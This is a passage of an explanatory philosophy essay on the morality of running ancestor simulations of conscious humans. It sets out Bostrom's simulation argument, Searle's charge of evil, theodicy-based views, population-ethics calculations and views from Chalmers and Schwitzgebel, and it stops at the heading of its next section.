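# Whether it would be evil to create conscious simulated humans who suffer and die

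## Ancestor simulations and the question of their morality

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilisation's own past, or a variation on it, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. They would see, remember and make plans as real people do. If their history were anything like the actual one, they would also go hungry, bury their children and die. Nobody has built one. Philosophers first used the idea in an argument about whether people already live in a simulation. The idea also raised the moral question of whether it would be right to create such a world.

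The simulators are whoever designs, starts or runs the simulation. A simulated person is a conscious human mind that exists as a computation running inside the simulation.

Most programs called simulations do not raise this question. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and computes how heat, air and moisture move between them. A drought in the model is a run of low numbers, and the model contains no people who could go thirsty. A video game comes closer because its characters scream and fall over, but the scream is only a sound file with a rule for when to play it. The essayist Rick Searle discussed this comparison with a reader in the comments under *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 post on his blog Utopia or Dystopia. He wrote that people can kill thousands of game characters without a qualm because the characters have no subjective experience at all. If they did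 have such experience, hurting them would be a wrong like any other.

Unlike the game, an ancestor simulation would compute the workings of each inhabitant's brain in enough detail to produce conscious experience. It could also include characters that behave like people but experience nothing, and if it had only those, it would be a very elaborate game.

### The assumption about minds

All this assumes that a computer could have experiences. This assumption is called substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. If it is true, silicon can produce experiences as brain tissue does, provided the right processes run on it.

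In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, the paper that gave ancestor simulations their name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) assumes a fairly modest version of substrate independence. On this version, a computer would have experiences if it replicated the structure of a human brain's processes in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron. He does not assume that substrate independence is a necessary truth, or that any program that talks and acts like a human must be conscious. He takes the modest version as given and thinks it is widely accepted, though he concedes that the general thesis has opponents.

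Someone who rejects even the modest version would say that no program suffers, so an ancestor simulation is morally no worse than a war film. The rest of the debate is about what would follow if the inhabitants did feel.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom published the paper in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003, and it is mainly about probability rather than ethics. It concerns what he calls a posthuman civilisation, one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the supply of matter and energy allow. He sets no date for reaching this stage, which might take decades or hundreds of thousands of years.

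Such a civilisation, he argues, could run ancestor simulations using very little of its computing power. The estimates he collects of the computing needed to match one human brain range from about 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and he puts the whole mental history of humankind at very roughly 10^32 to 10^35 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate all of that history in a ten-millionth of a second or less. The argument would still hold if these figures were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

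The simulators can save some computing power by leaving out the inside of the Earth, simulating distant stars only roughly, and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. If an inhabitant notices a flaw, they can erase his memory of it, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. They cannot simplify the brains in the same way, and Bostrom expects most of the computing power to go to simulating them, and so to the minds that might suffer.

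The argument then runs as follows. Suppose that a fair share of civilisations like the present human one reach the posthuman stage, and that a fair share of those run ancestor simulations in large numbers. Each of these civilisations had one original history and makes a great many simulated ones, so nearly everyone with human experiences lives inside a computer. Life in a simulation feels no different from life outside. A person who has nothing else to go on should therefore think it very likely that she is among the simulated majority. To avoid that conclusion she has to give up one of the two suppositions. So at least one of these three propositions is true:

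1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Hardly any posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. People now alive are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Bostrom asserts only that at least one of the three propositions is true, though readers often take him to be asserting the third. In the paper he recommends dividing one's belief roughly evenly among them, and in his annotated guide to the later debate, *The Simulation Argument*, he still holds that nobody has grounds to rule any of them out.

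### The passage on an ethical prohibition

For the second proposition to be true, practically all posthuman civilisations, and every wealthy individual in them, would have to refrain from running ancestor simulations that they could easily run. Bostrom considers two reasons they might all do so. They might lose interest, because the simulations teach them nothing and they have more efficient sources of pleasure. Or they might all come to recognise an ethical prohibition "because of the suffering that is inflicted on the inhabitants of the simulation".

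He gives the prohibition only a few lines and raises two doubts about it. The first is moral. He writes that, from the present point of view, "it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral", and that people tend to see humanity's existence as very valuable. The second is practical. Even if every advanced civilisation agreed that ancestor simulations were wrong, each would still need a social order able to stop its members from running them.

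Of the two doubts, only the moral one bears on whether running a simulation is wrong. Enforcement matters for estimating how many simulations exist, which is Bostrom's purpose, but it doesn't affect the ethical question, since people fail to prevent many things that are wrong. Bostrom says it is unclear whether creating a human race would be immoral, without claiming that it would be permissible. He offers the value people place on their own existence as a reason to hesitate before calling it immoral.

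Searle's essay replies to this passage. Searle thought Bostrom had taken the suffering too lightly. He argued that a civilisation advanced enough to run such a simulation would already have escaped pain and death, so running it would bring both back. He wrote that this might count as "not merely unethical but perhaps even evil".

The charge concerns what the descendants of present-day people may do with their computers. If Bostrom's third proposition is true, it also applies to whoever made this world, and present-day people are the ones wronged. Bostrom remarks that simulators would resemble gods to the people inside a simulation, because they could see everything that happened in it and override its laws of physics. Searle therefore turns to theodicy, the attempt to reconcile the goodness of a world's maker with the suffering in that world.

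### Two senses of "evil"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes two senses in which philosophers use Searle's word "evil". In the broad sense, evil is anything bad, from a toothache or a harmless lie to a murder. A natural evil, such as a hurricane, is one that no agent caused intentionally or through negligence, while a moral evil is one that an agent did cause in one of these ways. Theologians use the broad sense when they discuss the problem of evil, the puzzle of how a world made by an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God could contain any evil.

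In its narrow sense, "evil" is the gravest term of moral condemnation. The philosopher Marcus Singer called it "the worst possible term of opprobrium imaginable". It applies only to agents and their actions, so a hurricane cannot be evil in this sense. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act evil rather than merely wrong.

An ancestor simulation would contain evil in the broad sense, which covers any suffering, even a simulated toothache. This does not show that the simulators have done evil in the narrow sense. Parents know that any child they have will fall ill, grieve and one day die, and hardly anyone thinks them evil for having the child. Running the simulation could also be careless, selfish or even seriously wrong without being evil in the narrow sense, which is the strongest condemnation of an act. Anyone who makes that charge has to show why each of these lesser criticisms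 is inadequate.

Searle's essay moves between the narrow and broad senses of "evil" within two sentences. "Perhaps even evil" is a verdict on an act, harsher than "unethical", so it uses the narrow sense. The next sentence is about theodicy and the natural, moral and metaphysical evil in the world, which is evil in the broad sense. A reader who misses the change may conclude that a list of the world's miseries proves its maker wicked. The list shows how much the simulators would have to justify, but not whether they could justify it.

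Simulation does blur the distinction between natural and moral evil. To the inhabitants, an earthquake is a natural evil, but if the simulators chose to include it or negligently let it happen, it is a moral evil by the definition above. Some philosophers of religion have used this idea to shift the blame for natural evil from God to the simulators. *Natural evil: the simulation solution*, a paper described in Bostrom's guide, suggests that earthquakes and malaria might be the doing of simulators to whom God gave free will.

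### How far brain emulation has come

The technology is a long way off. Researchers working towards it use the term whole-brain emulation for a computer model that matches a brain's inner causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Bostrom's modest assumption about consciousness covers the emulation but not the diary model.

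Nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the connections between its cells measures about a cubic millimetre. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with that many, but they estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for very small animals. The latest, published in September 2026, covers the roughly 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports. Hobbyists soon had versions of it playing video games, and one Reddit user worried that they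 were torturing the virtual fly. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious, because the diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or timing, nor the electrical properties of the cells. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a five-year plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists have yet to collect, amid doubts about whether it is feasible. The Asimov Press essay, whose author helped write the 2025 report, forecasts a full human emulation within the next few decades, while the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that fine-grained emulations may not be feasible "for decades, if ever". An ancestor simulation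 would need not just one emulated brain but a whole population of them, with a world to live in.

### Three positions

People disagree about the question in three main ways, all of which appear on the page where Searle published his essay. Searle thinks running an ancestor simulation would be gravely wrong and perhaps evil, because the simulators would be making conscious people suffer and die, probably out of idle curiosity.

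Others think creating such simulations could be permissible, or even good. Bostrom leans toward this view in his remark about the value of the human race but does not fully commit to it. A commenter who signed himself Toby went further. He suggested that pain is not bad in itself, and that a simulated universe, including its suffering, could be good if creating information and learning were the highest values.

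The remaining position is that an ancestor simulation would add no suffering to the world. Another commenter, James Cross, held that its inhabitants would be "no more real than the video game characters", even if their programming let them experience suffering. A second version of the position grants that the inhabitants have real feelings, but concerns an exact rerun, in which they have the same experiences, moment for moment, as people who lived before. On this view, repeating pain that the world already contained does not add to it.

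## The case that it would be evil

In his 2013 essay on Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle wanted to show why an advanced civilisation might forbid ancestor simulations, and why it might have little interest in them anyway. The charge of evil takes up a single sentence. His reasons for it lie scattered through the rest of the essay, and in order they run like this:

1. A civilisation that can create realistic worlds with fully conscious people in them has almost certainly escaped pain and death.
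2. A realistic ancestor simulation contains both, so running one brings them back into existence.
3. The simulators know this before they start, and they could make a kinder world or none at all.
4. Their motive is probably a curiosity that does their society no good.

Searle concludes that running the simulation might be unethical and perhaps even evil. He also hedges some steps in his argument, writing that the civilisation will "almost definitely" have escaped pain and death, and that its curiosity would "likely" be useless. Some caution is sensible, since nobody knows what a posthuman civilisation would want. He is more confident in judging the simulators if people now alive are simulated, saying it seems pretty clear that they "should be declared inhumane". He seems to allow one exception, for a civilisation that needs the simulation to survive.

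When people say that suffering is not real because it is simulated, Rick Searle asks whether they would willingly change places with a burn victim. If this world turned out to be a simulation, burns would hurt exactly as much as before. This shows that a felt pain is no less painful for being simulated, but it doesn't show that a computer can feel. The better-known philosopher John Searle tied consciousness to the biology of the brain and denied that a digital computer could reproduce it. Rick Searle's argument works only if that view is false.

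The argument starts with the simulators' own comfort, which may seem odd, since a torturer does no less harm if he is in pain himself. Searle explained the reason in a reply to a reader. Bostrom is a transhumanist, and Searle describes transhumanism's main aims as abolishing pain and death through science and technology, with the philosopher David Pearce as the best example. Searle thought someone with those aims could not treat the return of pain and death as a minor objection. To this extent he is accusing transhumanists of inconsistency, and a reader who has no wish to abolish death can dismiss the accusation.

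The simulators' comfort also matters for a reason unrelated to transhumanism. Parents today cannot give a child a life free of illness and death, but the simulators have such lives themselves. They know from their own experience that conscious beings can live without pain, and they could presumably create simulated people who live the same way. So they cannot use the usual excuse for having children, that every human life comes with some suffering.

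Even if all four premises are true, Searle needs a principle that connects them to the conclusion that creating the simulation would be evil. He never states one, but it would have to be roughly that it is evil to knowingly make innocent people suffer and die for a trivial reason when one could easily avoid it. Most people would agree if the victims were ordinary people. Nearly everyone would think a scientist was evil if he released plague in a town because he wondered how fast it would spread. The dispute is largely about whether the simulators are like that scientist.

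### The negligent parent and the missing improvements

Searle borrows part of his case from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century arguments about God. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that this is the best of all possible worlds, and Christian writers explained human cruelty as something God must allow if people are to have free will. Someone running a simulation could similarly argue that a realistic human history needs people who can choose, and that they will sometimes choose to hurt each other.

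The seventeenth-century French philosopher Pierre Bayle compared a creator who reasons like this to a negligent parent. As Searle tells it, parents have to give their children some freedom if the children are to grow up morally, but no parent would give a child a freedom knowing it would end in severe injury or death.

The comparison fits simulators well. A parent can only guess what a child will do, but the makers of an ancestor simulation have historical records. If they start the simulation in 1900 and keep it close to the original history, they know roughly how the world wars will begin in 1914 and 1939. If they let events diverge, they can't predict the details, but they can still expect wars because their own history had so many.

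Free will also leaves much of the suffering unexplained. Nobody inside the simulation chose its earthquakes and pandemics, and Searle gives death more weight than any of these because it happens to everyone. He cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who saw no sign of concern for human beings in the world. Searle asks on Hume's behalf why someone who engineered the world would leave out the obvious "tweaks". For instance, hunger would not need to hurt if eating were pleasurable enough to make people eat.

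In his 2018 paper *Natural evil*, where he blames natural disasters on simulators, the philosopher Barry Dainton points out that elephants rarely get cancer. They have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one. He cites a 2016 estimate that childhood cancers kill around 80,000 people a year. A designer who could write the human genome could have given humans the same protection as elephants.

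Hume's complaint is somewhat weaker against the makers of an ancestor simulation than against God, because they, unlike God, have an original to copy. Each improvement would take the simulation further from the history they wanted to see. A twentieth century without hunger or childhood cancer, for example, would be a different century. They therefore have a reason to leave the suffering in, but they would have to argue that an accurate history is worth so much pain, and Searle thinks it is not.

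### Makers who cannot help and makers who prefer not to

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) reaches a similar verdict in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*. He asks what kind of makers would have created the world as it is, if it is a simulation. He puts the chance that it is one at between 0.1% and 1%. His paper is a reply to David Chalmers, who puts the chance at 25% or more and argued in his book *Reality+* that life in a simulation need not be much worse than life outside one. Chalmers says that people in a large and stable simulation would still have real emotions, interactions and accomplishments. Schwitzgebel assumes for the sake of argument that we live in such a simulation, and objects to its makers.

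The world contains much suffering that looks unnecessary, from tooth decay to the Holocaust. Schwitzgebel argues that its makers either cannot prevent this suffering or prefer not to. If they cannot, they are pathetic, because they launched the world and then found that they could not even give Hitler a heart attack, which might have prevented enormous atrocities without looking like a miracle. Schwitzgebel calls such a lack of control a terrible design mistake.

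Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that the makers prefer not to make easy repairs, because anyone with the power to create a world probably has the power to adjust it. Bostrom's simulators can rewind a few seconds and edit a memory, so they could surely cure a sick child. Perhaps the maker is a teenager who likes the guns and uniforms, a scientist who treats the inhabitants as laboratory animals, or an artist who thinks the work needs atrocities. Schwitzgebel takes the absence of easy repairs to suggest that the makers are "cruel or at best grossly irresponsible".

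Being unable to help the simulated people would not excuse the simulators either. If they knew they would lose control once the program started, they had a strong reason not to start it. Someone who sends an empty lorry rolling downhill into a village is to blame for the damage, even though they cannot stop it halfway.

Simulators, unlike an all-knowing God, could plead that they didn't realise anyone inside could suffer. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, the philosopher Dustin Crummett (2020) considers programmers who did not realise that the people in their simulation would be conscious. He argues that they must have known there was some chance of it and went ahead anyway. That would make them reckless. Searle's case would be a little weaker if they were only reckless, since he assumes that the simulators know what they are doing.

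Schwitzgebel considers two replies from the theological tradition. The first, adapted from Leibniz, is that the simulators made the best world their technology allowed, and that saving one child would have led to something worse. The second, adapted from the philosopher Eleonore Stump, is that people suffer only what gives them the best chance to flourish. He allows that these replies might conceivably be true, but they are reasonable only for someone who already knows that the maker is good. Some believers think they know that about God, but people have little reason to expect kindness from a simulator.

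Schwitzgebel also argues that if the makers are cruel or irresponsible, this world is worse than one in which nature caused the same suffering. A child's death through murder or neglect is worse than the same child's death in an accident that nobody could have foreseen. The child may suffer just as much in the accident, so the extra badness must lie in what somebody did or failed to do. Schwitzgebel adds that simulators owe their people much more benevolence than a stranger would, because they are responsible for these people's existence and for how happy or miserable they are.

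Schwitzgebel's comparison supports a charge of serious wrongdoing better than a charge of evil. Murder and neglect are very different crimes, and many neglectful parents are lazy or overwhelmed without being evil. His verdict could apply to simulators like them as well as to cruel ones.

### How an earthquake becomes somebody's fault

An earthquake in a simulated world is a moral evil rather than a natural one if the simulators chose it or carelessly allowed it. Tectonic plates still cause the earthquake, but the simulators chose a world with tectonic plates. Dainton compares them to the designers of the Grand Theft Auto video games, which contain a lot of violence because the designers put it there.

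Dainton calls this the simulation solution because it solves a problem for people who believe in God. They commonly explain moral evil by saying that God lets people do wrong because freedom is worth having. That explanation does not cover diseases and earthquakes, which no human chose. Older writers extended it to these by blaming demons or the sin of Adam and Eve. Crummett points out that animals suffered for several hundred million years before any human could sin. Simulators could be responsible for that suffering too, since they would have designed the whole system.

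Dainton offers the idea in God's defence. Crummett thinks it is worth taking seriously but takes no position on its overall merits. David Kyle Johnson uses it against believers in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011), arguing that those who claim to know God exists are committed to thinking that the universe is most likely a computer simulation. He expects them to find this very unpalatable.

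Either way, the idea clears God only by blaming the simulators, and in Johnson's version the blame is severe. In a series of blog posts, Johnson (2012) imagines a neighbour, Caleb, who he knows for certain could never do anything heinous. All the evidence indicates that Caleb has murdered an infant. The sensible conclusion is that someone else did it, not that murdering infants is acceptable. In the same way, a believer who knows that God is perfectly good, and who sees a world with disasters built into its laws, should conclude that someone else wrote the laws. This reasoning works only if writing them was heinous, because God could have written them himself if doing so were innocent.

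Johnson gave a cruder comparison in a reply to a reader. A machine that kills puppies is not evil in an empty house. But if he installed such machines at home and then made his puppy live there, nobody could call him morally good, even if the puppy always happened to avoid them. By this standard, the simulators do wrong as soon as they expose people to danger.

Some theologians say that disasters give people opportunities for courage and compassion. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, Johnson (2012) responds with the example of a film villain who causes disasters with a giant laser and thinks he is doing everyone a favour by creating these opportunities. Johnson says people would lock him up and would not think he had a good point. The same reason would presumably not excuse a simulator either.

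None of this proves that simulators would be doing wrong. Crummett defines moral evils as those that result from somebody's wrongdoing, so a simulated earthquake counts as one only if it was wrong to make a world with earthquakes in it. If it was permissible, the earthquake isn't a moral evil, even though somebody caused it. The simulation solution assumes that the simulators are guilty but leaves open how guilty they are. Johnson speaks of heinous acts, while Crummett mentions malice and recklessness and suggests elsewhere in the paper that the simulators may simply have been indifferent.

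Dainton also discusses a much clearer case of evil world-making, the virtual hells in Iain Banks's 2010 novel *Surface Detail*, where billions of conscious inhabitants suffer intense pain for what feels to them like vast stretches of time. Dainton uses them to argue that inflicting agony on innocent people is wrong whether their flesh is real or simulated. The builders of those hells wanted the torment, whereas the makers of an ancestor simulation would want the history and might gladly remove the pain if they could keep everything else. That difference matters morally, although it would not lessen the inhabitants' suffering.

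### Lem's stories

In "The Seventh Sally", a 1965 story by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, the robot inventor Trurl meets a cruel king whose subjects have driven him into exile. Trurl builds him a miniature kingdom in a box, with towns, armies and subjects to oppress. When Trurl proudly tells his friend Klapaucius about it, Klapaucius is appalled that he has given a tyrant a people to torment. Trurl protests that the subjects are only a model. Klapaucius answers that a perfect imitation of a sufferer suffers, and challenges him to prove that they feel nothing. The two friends fly back to put things right and find that the tiny people have already overthrown the king.

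Trurl meant no harm. He was pleased with his own cleverness and did not ask whether the subjects could feel, which makes him much like Crummett's reckless programmer. The cruelty comes from the king. An ancestor simulation would not need a king from outside, because a faithful copy of human history would include many tyrants.

"Non Serviam" (1971) is written as a review of an imaginary scientific book. The book's author, a professor, has created conscious beings called personoids, who live in a purely mathematical world and argue about whether somebody made them. One of them, ADAN, concludes that they would owe such a maker no service. The title is Latin for "I will not serve", words traditionally attributed to Lucifer. As Rook Damon relates in *The Refusal*, the professor loves his personoids. He is neither cruel nor idle, so Searle's remark about useless curiosity hardly fits him. The remaining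 objection is that he made thinking beings for his own research and that they cease to exist when his experiment ends.

Searle discussed Lem in a later post on Utopia or Dystopia, *Summa Technologiae, or why the trouble with science is religion*. In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae*, Lem imagines a designer who makes a universe for intelligent beings and whose main difficulty is to keep them from finding out that it is artificial. If they suspected anything, they would feel like prisoners and look for a way out, so he must make the exit impossible to guess. Searle comments that people who imagine themselves as creators seem unable to escape the moral failings that believers might once have held against God. Deceiving the simulated people would be a further charge, separate from their pain and death. Dainton does not think the deceit is very serious, at least in a shared simulation,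 where the other people are real and everyone can see the same table.

Lem also drew a conclusion about the actual world. In an interview published in 1981 and quoted in Rothfork's *Lem*, he called himself an atheist "for moral reasons" because the world seemed to him so painfully put together that he preferred to think nobody had made it on purpose. Schwitzgebel says nearly the same when he hopes that everything rests on a large, stable rock.

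### What a critic has to deny

Searle counts the pain and death in a simulated history but leaves out the rest. Its inhabitants would also fall in love, make jokes and raise children. Dainton thinks the people in the vast majority of simulated worlds may well have lives very much worth living. If he is right, the simulators might have done more good than harm.

A critic can also question whether the simulation makes any pain happen again, at least if it is an exact rerun. Separately, a critic can doubt that the deaths make the simulation evil, because creating someone who will eventually die is not the same as killing them.

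The scientist who releases plague harms people who would otherwise have been fine. The simulated people, however, would never have existed without the simulators, so it is hard to say whom the simulators have wronged, at least if the simulated lives are worth living.

Nobody has met the makers of such a simulation, so the claim that they would act out of idle curiosity is a guess. Johnson (2012) lists some more serious uses. Historians could see how the Second World War would have turned out if Hitler had known about the D-Day landings, and politicians could examine the effects of a law before passing it. He adds that a simulated world would make a splendid computer game, which is closer to what Searle had in mind. Dainton suggests research, amusement and art, and argues that makers who do not know everything may have no way to find out how a complex world will develop except to build it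 and wait. Still, a good purpose would be a poor excuse for the suffering if characters who feel nothing could serve it just as well.

Searle gives no argument for his opening claim that such a civilisation will have escaped pain and death. A civilisation could have enormous computers without having cured ageing. If it got rid of pain and death because it had come to hate them, it seems less likely to run the simulation, and Searle would then be condemning something that nobody does.

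A critic could accept every premise and conclude only that creating the simulation is unethical, not that it is evil. Searle does not say what makes a very wrong act evil. A simulator who enjoys the suffering seems worse than one who never gave it much thought, even if the inhabitants suffer equally under both.

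## The case that it could be permissible or even good

Most people are glad that humanity exists, even though they know about the plagues and massacres and know that everybody dies. This view underlies Bostrom's doubt that creating a human race is immoral. An ancestor simulation would contain the same kinds of pain as the original history, and everyone in it would also die. Anyone who thinks the original was worth having can't condemn the simulation merely for containing suffering and death.

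The online essay *Resurrection through simulation* gives a similar reply to the objection that an ancestor simulation would recreate a huge amount of suffering: humans suffer a great deal, but very few would rather not exist. This is weaker evidence that human lives are good than it seems, because evolution would have made people cling to life whether or not their lives went well. The people who can answer the question are also unrepresentative. Through most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and nobody can ask them whether their lives were worth living. A simulation covering several thousand years would include many such children, and relatively few of its people would have vaccines and anaesthetics.

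People can also be glad of a result without approving of the act that caused it. A woman may be glad to be alive and still think her parents were reckless to have a child during a famine. Simulators would be choosing to start a history, so their defenders need some principle about how the good and bad in people's lives add up and when the result justifies creating those people.

### The total view

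The simplest such principle comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, where a person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. A life adds to the sum if it has more good than bad in it, and subtracts from the sum if it has more bad than good.

Suppose that ten simulators have excellent, painless lives worth 9 each and are considering simulating twenty people from the past. Sixteen of the twenty would have ordinary human lives, with 8 units of good and 3 of suffering, for a net worth of 5 each. The other four would have dreadful lives worth −6 each. The simulators could instead use the computer to simulate a gentler world, in which all twenty people have lives worth 8.

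| What the simulators run | Their own welfare | Welfare of the simulated people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 9 = 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The ancestor simulation | 90 | (16 × 5) − (4 × 6) = 56 | 146 |
| The gentler world | 90 | 20 × 8 = 160 | 250 |

On the total view, running the ancestor simulation is better than running nothing, even though it brings suffering into a world that had none. This answers Searle's complaint that the simulators could have made no world at all, but not his complaint that they could have made a kinder one, since the kinder world would have much higher total wellbeing. A simulator with a duty to produce the best outcome would have to run the kinder world instead.

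Many people who agree that more welfare is better don't accept such a strict duty. They think a couple may have a child even if the money would do more good elsewhere. On this view, the ancestor simulation could be good and permissible without being the best thing to do. But the same people would probably criticise a couple who, out of curiosity, chose to have a child who would often be in pain when they could just as easily have had a healthy one, and Searle's simulators look rather like that couple.

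The result also depends on the numbers. If ten of the twenty people had dreadful lives and the other ten had ordinary ones, the simulation would add 50 − 60 = −10, and the total would fall to 80. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to real human history. A civilisation with Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run that history millions of times, which would multiply whatever gain or loss a single run produced.

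If we rank outcomes by average welfare, running the ancestor simulation makes things worse, because the average in the example falls from 9 to about 4.9. But the gentler world also lowers the average, to about 8.3. By the same reasoning, it would be bad for very happy parents to have a child who was only fairly happy, which few people believe. The total view is awkward too, because it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Simulators could produce such a population by running one drab and painful history after another.

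A more serious difficulty is that the sum is positive because the other sixteen people do well, which doesn't help the four with dreadful lives. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. One person can sensibly accept pain today for pleasure tomorrow, but someone who suffers for another person's pleasure gets nothing in return.

### Simulated happiness counts too

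The table counts the welfare of simulated people at full value. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, argues that this is correct. He says a being has moral status if people have to consider its welfare when they decide what to do, and he thinks a being has this status because it is capable of consciousness. In his thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five zombies, beings that behave like humans but experience nothing. When he polled people, most said the driver should kill the zombies. They were less sure when the choice was between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, and Chalmers is also unsure about that case.

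Chalmers also thinks that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious in the same way as the original. It follows that a simulated human has the same moral status as an ordinary one, and that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary person. Because this may seem unreasonable to someone who sees only computer processes, he asks readers to imagine that they are simulated and that their simulators want to kill five of them to save one person in the outside world. He finds it somewhat implausible that people in the outside world matter more because of where they live, or that people in short simulations matter less because they don't last as long.

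Some simulations are clearly wrong by this standard. Chalmers's example is an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans to learn how people react to torture. If the simulated humans are conscious, he says, this would be "morally horrific". Anyone planning an ancestor simulation that includes the Inquisition would have to answer the same objection.

But if simulated people's pain matters as much as anyone else's, so does their pleasure, and a simulated wedding can be as happy as any other. Searle insisted that the important thing is whether a being can feel, so he can't count simulated people's pain in full and dismiss their happiness as artificial.

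Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, gives a further reason to think that simulated lives could go well. He argues that life in a rich virtual world is roughly as valuable as life on a terraformed planet (one engineered to be habitable), which is roughly as valuable as life on Earth. So life in the virtual world is roughly as valuable as ordinary life. The terraformed planet's environment is artificial too, and hardly anyone would value its settlers' lives less for that.

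The simulators' motives need not spoil the lives of the people they simulate. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers said that people get their ethics and the meaning of their lives from their own consciousness and their dealings with one another, not from whoever created them. If he is right, simulated people could have lives they value even if they were created out of idle curiosity, though that motive may be a reason to think badly of the simulator.

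This doesn't settle when creating such people is permissible. In the same interview, Chalmers said that nobody should kill simulated beings for convenience, or create them indiscriminately and turn them off, but he did not rule out creating them with care.

### Chalmers's reply to Schwitzgebel

Chalmers comes closest to defending simulators in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), where he answers Schwitzgebel's view that if this world is a simulation, its makers are probably cruel or grossly irresponsible. He points out that this is the problem of evil with a simulator in God's place, so the traditional replies can also be used to defend a simulator. For example, there may be enough good in the world to outweigh the evil. Creating the world, "perhaps alongside other good worlds", would then be better than not creating it.

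The words about other good worlds suggest an answer to the objection that the simulators could have run a gentler world instead. Simulators who had already run all the gentler worlds they could think of might say that they ran human history as well, and that it took nothing away from the others. They could say this honestly only if they had a great deal of spare computing power and a reason not to use it for more copies of the gentler worlds. That reason might be that a second copy adds nothing new, or that real human history has some value of its own.

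Chalmers does not claim that the good outweighs the evil. He thinks such replies are about as convincing for a simulator as they are for God. But simulators are easier to defend in one respect. Believers must explain why a perfect being would make a world like this one, whereas nobody expects simulators to be perfect, and ordinary people do many permissible things that a perfect being might not.

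Chalmers suspects that any creator of this world is "at best morally imperfect". Nearly everyone is morally imperfect, though "at best" means the creator could be much worse. He also doubts that people should share Schwitzgebel's hope that there is no creator. People already know how much suffering there is, and he is not sure that learning of an imperfect creator would make things much worse for them. It might make them more afraid that the world would suddenly end, but it might also give them some hope of an afterlife.

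### A man who makes three million happy people

Eleven years before his critique, Schwitzgebel co-wrote a story about a much kinder simulator. *Reinstalling Eden* (Schwitzgebel and Bakker, 2013), published in *Nature*, describes a man called Eric who installs two conscious people, Adam and Eve, on a simulated island. He considers this as serious a decision as having children, and he thinks that making them suffer would be real cruelty and deleting them would be real murder. He gives them fruit and sunsets and keeps out predators. When they want company, he adds more islands and more people, and nobody ages or dies.

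Eric soon has three million of these simulated people, whom he calls Archipelagans. He reasons much as a believer in the total view would. He spends his savings and his children's college fund on hard drives, and tours the country telling audiences that humanity could do nothing greater than create as many excellent simulated lives as possible. When a virus gets into his computer, he spends the money for his kidney treatment on saving the Archipelagans.

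He also experiments with their suffering. He finds that "a little suffering gives them depth, better art, richer intellect", but he is careful not to add too much. This could justify some pain in an ancestor simulation, since people do sometimes become wiser or kinder through hardship, but the defence is limited. Schwitzgebel's later critique mentions a three-year-old dying slowly of Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited illness that destroys the nervous system, and no child that age gains depth or makes better art because of it. Eric could choose how much pain to add and stop when it no longer did any good, but the makers of an ancestor simulation would include the disease because it was part of the history. His Archipelago is much more like the gentler world in the table.

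A friend takes over the computer from Eric and tells the rest of the story. He describes himself as more of a Kantian, and less impressed by happiness. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and Eric had been adjusting his people's feelings partly to see what art they would make. The friend remembers a boy in one of the audiences who wondered whether Shakespeare would still have any value if someone could produce trillions of Shakespeares with one click. Eric answered as if the boy were worried about the numbers, but the friend thinks the boy couldn't stomach one man having the power to make all those people so easily.

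The friend can't bring himself to use that power, so he gives the Archipelagans science and leaves them to run their own world. They discover what they are, call him up and ask for God, and begin to rewrite their own minds. They then merge into a single being, which sets off a nuclear bomb over Jerusalem to prove its strength. The friend decides to kneel the next time it speaks.

Searle objects to the suffering and death, while the friend objects to one person having such power over others, however happy they are. Parents have a great deal of power over a baby, but they lose most of it as the child grows up, and they can't turn its sadness up or down. There may well be something arrogant about Eric, but it would be strange to call him evil when he gives up his kidney treatment to keep three million people happy. So if making an ancestor simulation is evil, the suffering and death in it must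 be a large part of the reason.

### Bringing back the dead

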